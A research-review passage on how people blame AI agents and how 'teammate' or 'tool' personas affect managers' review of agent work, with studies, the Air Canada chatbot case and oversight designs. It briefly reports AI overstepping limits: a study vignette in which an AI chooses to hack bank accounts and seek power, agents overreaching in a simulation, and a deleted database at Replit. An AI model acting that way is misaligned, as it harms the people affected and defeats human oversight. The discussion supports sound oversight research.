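A larger survey, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), supports a loose link between how much mind people attribute to an AI and how responsible they hold it. In the survey, 975 people in the United States rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a rock to an adult human. AI systems that people credited with more agency or more feeling also scored higher on moral agency, which combined how wrong it would be for the system to harm a person with how much it deserved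 to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

Among AI systems, people saw the most agency in Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy (39 out of 100), but gave the highest score for moral agency to a Tesla Full Self-Driving car (55, about the same as a chimpanzee, compared with 94 for an adult human). A likely reason is that a car can kill someone and a board-game program can't. If so, how much people blame an office agent will depend on what it can damage as well as how clever it seems.

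A persona can also reduce blame. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. People blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary one, as the autonomy explanation predicts, but they blamed Iris less than the plain self-driving car, by slightly under half a standard deviation (p = .03).

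Waytz and colleagues had expected this. The name and voice made the car seem more thoughtful, and people who trust a driver's competence are less likely to blame that driver when someone else causes the crash. The other vehicle was clearly at fault in their accident, so the result doesn't show how people would judge Iris for a crash it caused. Their measure of blame also combined the car with its engineers and the company that made it, so the persona may have reduced blame for the company, the car or both.

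### How far perceived autonomy explains blame

The most direct test of the autonomy explanation comes from Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. About 160 people read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts after dealing with a user, and then rated the user and the AI separately. These are the average ratings of blame, from 0 to 100:

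| Who chose what | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for money and told the AI to hack accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack accounts | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Blame shifted from the user to the AI in the second version, where the AI had more freedom, as we would expect if blame depends on autonomy. But the second user also made an innocent request, whereas the first had ordered a crime, and that is reason enough to blame the second user less.

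The AI had even more freedom in the third version than in the second, choosing to seek power before it decided that it needed money, but blame hardly changed. People may therefore care less about how much freedom an AI has overall than about whether it chose the harmful act. An office agent that chooses an illegal way to meet an assigned sales target may be blamed as much as one that sets its own targets.

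Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. People now saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when the human did what the AI had done in the original story. This resembles the bank result, in a story that made clear who did what.

In a further version, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. People saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of one, but they did not see the AI as any less of a cause. In the bank studies, participants could assign responsibility only to the two teammates, not to the AI's supplier or the executives who decided to use it for lending. If the slider had included them, participants might have assigned them some of the responsibility they gave to the human employee.

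Perceived autonomy therefore explains why people blame a human more than an AI in the same role, and why they blame an independent machine more than a controlled one. It does not explain why people blamed Iris less than an equally autonomous car without a name. It also does not easily explain why managers at companies with AI agents on the org chart took less accountability for ALEX-3's documents than for those of the human Alex, the reverse of what people did in the imaginary bank. Seeing agents in formal positions may have convinced these managers that an agent has real discretion, but nobody asked them whether they believed this.

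A Japanese experiment fits even less well. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), 48 people played a ten-round game for money with a human, a small robot and a computer in turn. The partner's choices followed a fixed mix, and the researchers gave players a false figure for average winnings, so everyone earned less than they expected without a clear reason. The type of partner made no significant difference to whom players held responsible. Players who saw more agency in the robot after the game thought it contributed less to their poor result.

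Kawai and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people find it hard to believe an intelligent robot made the mistake. The finding is tentative because the study had 48 players and did not control how much agency each of them perceived. But it partly resembles the result for Iris. People who see more agency in a machine can blame it because it seems free to have acted differently, or look for the mistake elsewhere because it seems good at its job.

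Whether people blame a machine more for seeming to have agency or less for seeming capable may depend on how clear the cause of the harm is. In the stories by Dawtry and Callan, Joo, and Carro and Lagnado, the machine was plainly involved in the harm, and people blamed it more when they saw it as having more agency. When another car caused the crash, or nobody could tell what had gone wrong, people blamed the machine less if it seemed more capable. This explanation fits most of the results, but I know of no experiment designed to test it.

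There is some evidence that giving an agent a persona makes it seem more independent, which also matters to a company choosing a persona. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as able to feel made people think it was more autonomous, and that describing it as autonomous had a weaker effect on how much people thought it could feel. In Joo's vaccine and censorship stories, the human details raised the AI's perceived agency from 2.88 to 3.69 out of 7, although those details did not mention what the AI was allowed to decide. A friendly persona could therefore make an agent seem to have more discretion than its permissions give it.

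Such a persona would probably draw some extra blame to an agent that had clearly done something wrong. There is much less evidence that it would reduce blame for the person supervising the agent, because the blame people assigned to humans mostly stayed the same when they could rate everyone separately. The supervisor is more likely to escape blame when the format forces a choice. An incident report with space for only one cause forces a choice in the same way as the slider in the bank studies, so entering "Tony" leaves no room to name a manager.

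Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their result might reverse if a company described its AI as having broad authority, or its employees as bound by procedure. They did not test this or compare an AI "teammate" with an AI "tool".

### An airline and its chatbot

However much people blame an AI, someone else has to pay for the damage. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for about $1,640 and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

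British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's interpretation of the argument, though press accounts could easily give the impression that the airline put it that way.

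Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers held that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

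The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, but calls it a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the lawyer Barry Sookman, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that follow pre-programmed rules.

Giving the chatbot a job title would probably not have helped Air Canada, because the airline's argument already covered human representatives. The tribunal also did not need to decide which employee should have caught the error. But inside a company, an employee who had little control over the AI can still be blamed. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend recording who could override the AI and which of its recommendations were binding.

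## Designing an agent's persona where unreviewed deviations are costly

A company has to answer for its agents' mistakes, but it can choose what to call the agents and how human they seem. That choice matters most when an agent's work may get only one review before a mistake does harm. For example, an accounts-payable agent might draft a payment to the wrong bank account, and the busy manager who approves it may be the last person who could stop it.

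### The case for a teammate

One argument for a teammate persona is that it may make people more willing to work with an agent. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, advises leaders to treat agents more like employees than like new technology, partly because this should improve adoption. The experiments give this only weak support. People who worked with a live language model trusted it more when it was presented as a teammate, but students who read about an AI newcomer were no more willing to work with a "teammate" than with a "tool". In an experiment by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, introducing ALEX-3 as an employee did not make managers more eager to adopt AI either. The same team notes that some leaders hope a human-like AI will show investors and customers how ambitious the company is, a benefit that these experiments could not detect.

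*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that, for the sake of coordination, human handlers paired with military AI systems should view them as teammates, even if the systems are not really agents. It also recommends that handlers help with troubleshooting and repairs so that they know why something went wrong. The paper recognises that handlers may care too much about a system they may have to sacrifice. An office manager might similarly hesitate to suspend a failing agent that everyone calls a colleague. The manager could also help troubleshoot an agent plainly labelled as a tool, so the benefit of taking part doesn't depend on the persona.

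Evidence that human–AI teams work well does not necessarily support giving an agent a teammate persona. The usual definition of such a team requires people to see the AI as a teammate, but *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) concludes that many of the experiments it analysed would not meet a strict version of that definition.

Supporters also want agents that speak up. People may expect a teammate to raise problems, whereas *Emerging Scholars' Showcase* describes an AI in the tool role as doing only what people tell it to do. But developers can build and test this behaviour whatever the agent's title. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated organisation, grades whether they take problems to the person who decides and correct people who are acting on a false belief. It has 64 checks across 48 tasks for whether an agent gives clear answers even when they are unwelcome.

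The persona may affect how people take a warning. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that people who see an AI as a tool treat a disagreement with it as a technical matter to settle by looking at the data. People who see it as human-like may take the disagreement personally and think the AI unsupportive. For example, if an agent holds an invoice that a manager wants to pay today, a manager who sees the agent as a tool might ask which field failed to match, while one who sees it as a teammate might think it was being obstructive. Matthews and colleagues also think a human-like agent could reach a compromise through conversation. They call their theory preliminary, and it gives no clear reason to expect managers to heed a teammate's warnings more than a tool's.

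### The case against a teammate

In *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, Groom and Nass (2007) made an early case against treating robots as teammates, about a decade after Nass had tried to make a computer a member of the "blue team". They argued that people would distrust and reject robots because robots lack a sense of self and the human-like mental models that teammates share. Part of this argument is now dated, because an agent that remembers last week's meeting and can describe a colleague's plan has at least a working substitute for a shared mental model. But the agent still has no personal stake in the result, and a human teammate's stake is one reason to rely on that person's work.

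Tong describes how the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers the word "supertool" to "teammate". In work published in 2020, Shneiderman argued that designers who copy human teamwork neglect what computers do differently from people and blur the responsibility of the humans in charge. Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told Communications of the ACM that calling AI a "partner" is a mistake, because an AI only gives answers and, unlike a person, has no feelings to take into account. In the same article, Karen Panetta, a dean at Tufts University, called it "essential" for people to partner with AI, but she also insisted on keeping humans involved in its decisions, so she and Etzioni disagree more about the word than about who should be in control.

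Practitioners associate the word "tool" with control. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers who found a use of AI acceptable usually described the AI as a tool, and they linked this description with human review, a limited task and a clear owner for the final decision. They had also built their interfaces and workflows to maintain these conditions, so a company that changes "teammate" to "tool" without adding human review can't expect the same control.

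Many people on both sides recommend similar safeguards. Fuller wants agents to have defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, with humans responsible for oversight. Kropp told Fortune (2026) that the ALEX-3 team was not telling companies to keep AI off their org charts or to avoid naming it. The loss of recall among managers whose companies have AI agents on an org chart is the most direct evidence that a persona can weaken these safeguards, but it is only suggestive.

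### "Support" and "sidekick"

The dispute continues in engineering psychology, where the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays called *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). Some researchers prefer a term between "tool" and "teammate", such as "support", which *What's in a Name?* recommends.

Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) propose the term "sidekick", which in popular fiction means a companion who does some of the work and helps the hero do the rest. In *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate*, they apply it to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and report that it gave them design ideas that earlier approaches would not have. This doesn't show that users check a sidekick's work any better, but the idea suggests a useful feature for a payments agent, which the company could build without calling the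 agent a sidekick. Besides drafting the payment, the agent could help the manager check it, for instance by showing the invoice beside the purchase order with the differences marked.

A modest title can also mislead people about how much authority an agent has. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) classifies workplace AI by who has the authority to decide and who is accountable. In its healthcare cases, the AI counted as an assistant because clinicians were expected to evaluate its suggestions and could overrule them as part of the job. AI counted as a manager where the organisation expected people to follow its output and justify any departure. If a finance manager can approve a "payments assistant" agent's draft payment with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it, the agent's draft has become the default despite the agent's title.

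### What developers call their own models

OpenAI sells "AI coworkers" through Frontier, but calls the model "the assistant" in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the versions from late 2025, OpenAI also instructs the model to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls Claude an "AI collaborator". Anthropic admits that the term isn't ideal, because it can suggest more shared ownership of the work than Claude usually has. It also compares Claude to an employee, but notes that Claude isn't paid and can't quit as a human can.

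These documents are mainly instructions for the models. A company that builds a payments agent on either firm's model can still give it a human name and put it on the organisation chart, and the manager who approves its drafts may never read the model developer's description. None of the experiments on labels tested "collaborator".

### Which parts of a persona researchers have tested

A company doesn't have to accept or reject a whole persona. It could give an agent a name without a job title, or a friendly tone without a place on the chart. Most experiments changed several parts together, though, so they offer little guidance on which parts to keep:

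| Part | Closest test | What changed | Tested alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Iris, the self-driving car; Tay, the AI with hobbies | Less blame on Iris, more on Tay | No, other human details came with it |
| Pronouns | Iris, which had a gender | Less blame | No, a name and voice came with it |
| Job title | Robot "supervisor" against "peer" and "subordinate"; AI "teammate" against "tool" | More blame on a supervisor; more perceived agency in a teammate | Yes, but not for its effect on recall |
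| Place on the chart | ALEX-3 | Lower recall where companies already used such charts | No, a name, title and six months' service came with it |
| Tone | A chatbot with a warm or a technical style | The warm one seemed more benevolent | Yes, for impressions |
| Claimed independence | "Autonomous robot" against "machine" | Slightly more blame | Yes, for blame |

The result on tone comes from research that Matthews and colleagues cite. None of these experiments shows how any single part affects the share of errors people catch.

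An experiment could vary the agent's human name, job title and place on the organization chart independently. Half of the managers reviewing the agent's work would see each feature, with all eight combinations represented. Each manager's result would then count in all three comparisons. If recall varies between managers about as much as it did in the ALEX-3 experiment, roughly 300 managers would be enough to detect a seven-point effect of any one feature. Detecting an effect half that size would require more than 1,000. All the managers would have to come from companies that already list agents on their charts, since that is where the label seemed to matter.

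Until someone runs such an experiment, the choice depends on judgment. Claims of independence are the easiest to decide because they can be true or false. If an agent can only draft payments, saying that it "manages" them misleads the manager about how much is left to check. An agent also needs an identifier so people can trace its actions, but "payments drafting agent 2" works as well as "Heath". Dropping "he" or "she" has almost no downside. On the organization chart, the company could list the agent under the person responsible for it instead of in its own box.

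The tone of the agent's memo deserves more care than it usually gets, because the manager reads the memo every day and the chart only occasionally. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that people mistake fluent writing for accurate writing. A memo that opens with the fields the agent couldn't match, rather than a cheerful summary, would show the manager where to start checking.

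### A payments agent and its manager

Suppose an agent drafts payments, and a manager reviews each draft and can ask a colleague for a second review. Results from managers with AI agents on their company's chart give a rough idea of what the title "AI employee" might do. Among these managers, recall was 37% when the AI was introduced as a tool and 30% when it was introduced as an employee, and requests for a second review rose from 50% to 72%.

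The table follows 1,000 harmful errors through the two reviews. In the first two columns, the second reviewer catches 37% of the errors still in the drafts. In the last column, the title makes the second reviewer less careful too, so they catch only 30%.

| | AI tool | AI employee | AI employee, both reviewers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the manager | 370 | 300 | 300 |
| Remaining errors that reach a second reviewer | 315 | 504 | 504 |
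| Caught by the second reviewer | 117 | 186 | 151 |
| Caught in total | 487 | 486 | 451 |
| Errors that get through | 513 | 514 | 549 |

If the title affects only the manager, about 70 more errors get past the first review, and the company must pay for 44% more second reviews to catch almost the same total. If the company kept the tool label but still paid for second reviews of 72% of the drafts, it would catch about 538 errors. If the title affects both reviewers, the company pays for the extra reviews and still misses 36 more errors than it would with the tool label.

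The paper's regression implies slightly higher recall, 39% for the tool and 32% for the employee. With those figures, the total is about 51% under both labels, but the employee total falls to about 48% if both reviewers are affected.

The tie holds only if the second reviewers catch about 37% of the remaining errors under either label. The employee title does better if they catch more, because more drafts reach them, and worse if they catch less. They may well catch less, since the errors the manager missed are probably the harder ones.

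The calculation makes several other assumptions:

- Managers catch errors in payment drafts at the same rate as the errors Wiles and colleagues planted in budgets and job descriptions, which managers reviewed against a 20-minute limit.
- Managers ask for a second review of individual drafts as often as they did for a whole batch of documents, when lottery-style tickets were at stake.
- Requests are unrelated to how many errors the manager missed. In the experiment they matched performance better with the employee introduction, which would help the employee title somewhat.
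- Every deviation is harmful, although some real ones would save a supplier a pointless delay.

The subgroup was also small, so the size of both effects is uncertain. Within the range the data allow, reviewers of an "AI employee" could catch anywhere from 40% to 56% of all errors, compared with 49% for the tool, so we can't tell from this example which label lets fewer errors through.

Roughly half of the errors get through under either label. If the manager caught 60% of them instead of 37%, the total share caught under the tool label would rise from 49% to about 67%, a much larger change than the label itself is likely to make. A company with costly payments to protect should therefore focus on the quality of the first review before the agent's label.

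### A named human owner

The most common recommendation is to make one person answerable for each agent. Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should have an owner who will be held responsible if it does something wrong. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) calls for a documented person, "not a committee". It also recommends that teams decide for each task whether that person approves every decision or supervises and steps in when necessary.

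Some indirect evidence supports this. Wiles and colleagues cite research in which people examined information more carefully when they expected others to evaluate their judgment. But their own study didn't test whether naming an owner restores the recall that managers lost with ALEX-3.

An owner may also get more blame than they deserve. In the imaginary bank, people held a human more responsible for a shared mistake when the human's teammate was an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* warns that companies may then mistake a fault in the system for an employee's carelessness. It recommends a safe channel for reporting near misses.

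*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Naming someone on a form as the owner of a payments agent does not give them that power, so the organisation should at least let them suspend the agent and change its permissions, and give them time to study its errors.

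### Minimum review standards

Wiles and colleagues also recommend minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions. One reason is that a manager may gain little from a careful check even when the company would gain a lot. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh their own costs and benefits, and finds that some will rationally delegate too much and check too little, even without any psychological bias. It also finds that tiny differences in people's ability to verify work may lead to very different behaviour.

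A simplified version shows why. Let p be the chance that a draft contains a harmful error, r the manager's recall, L the manager's personal loss if an error gets through, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays for the manager only if

p × r × L > c

Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error, a check costs $5 of the manager's time, and a missed error would cost the manager the equivalent of $600. For a manager who catches 40% of errors, a check saves $4.80 on average, so the manager skips it. At 45%, it saves $5.40 and is worth doing. If the company loses $2,000 on each missed error, even the first manager's check saves it $16 on average, so it would want both managers to check.

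Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that companies may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable. In the example, if only 0.2% of drafts contain an error, the manager with 40% recall needs a personal stake of more than $6,250 to make checking worthwhile, up from $625. At that error rate, the company would lose money by checking a typical draft. It would still gain from checking a payment on which an error could cost $50,000, so the standard should depend on what is at stake.

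A standard also has to name the right risks. The programmers who worked with a coding agent all had to run automatic checks, but they fixed only 39% of the defects that those checks didn't cover. An instruction to "review carefully" would probably achieve little, whereas a manager told to "compare the bank details with the supplier's record, and phone the supplier if they have changed" knows what could be wrong.

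None of these studies tested whether such a standard offsets a persona's effect. A company could find out by planting errors in some drafts, as airports do for baggage screeners, and measuring how many its managers catch. Planting errors also gives managers more reason to look, because it raises p. Before sending the payments, the company would have to remove any planted errors that managers missed.

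### Explicit scope

A written scope sets out what an agent may do without asking, but Yan's simulated day and the deleted database at Replit showed that writing one is not enough.

Limits on an agent's scope work better when software outside the agent enforces them. An agent without permission to release money can't release it, however much its manager trusts it and whatever its name is. The company could also block drafts to new bank accounts until someone has confirmed the details. None of the experiments measured how much such limits save. The limits can't catch a wrong amount in a draft the agent is allowed to prepare, so the manager still has to read it.

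Managers may also miss a pattern of small deviations. If an agent lets through mismatches of a few dollars, a fraudster could steal repeatedly without any single payment looking worth investigating. Gaube and colleagues recommend a separate layer of oversight for problems like this, in which someone studies the system's behaviour over many tasks and can redesign it. For the payments agent, that could mean a monthly review of every payment it scheduled despite a mismatch. The reviewer should see the payments that managers approved as well as those they questioned, because managers can't report mismatches they didn't notice.

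### Forced checks

A forced check makes people do something before they can approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction, rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. They point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A payments system could therefore ask the manager to enter the amount from the invoice before it shows the agent's figure.

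Forced checks have better experimental support than the other measures. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask to see it. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A company that chooses its review system by employees' ratings may therefore choose a less effective one.

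Yan's results also suggest that requiring a decision can help. People who had to approve every action allowed less overreach than those who wrote their own rules, but still allowed a lot, and the prompts lasted only one simulated day. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. A manager who has to retype every amount may soon copy it from the agent's memo without checking it.

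It therefore makes sense to reserve forced checks for the drafts where an error would do the most harm, and to vary what reviewers must do in them. Researchers could run the same check with each persona to see whether it removes the difference in recall. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test their recommendations together.

### The oversight duty in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

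The duty does not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

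Under the EU AI Act, an agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, while one that only drafts payments to suppliers probably would not. A company that presents its recruitment agent as an experienced colleague would have to consider whether the persona makes automation bias more likely, even though Article 14 doesn't regulate an agent's name or job title. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which a company can't determine from a log full of approvals.
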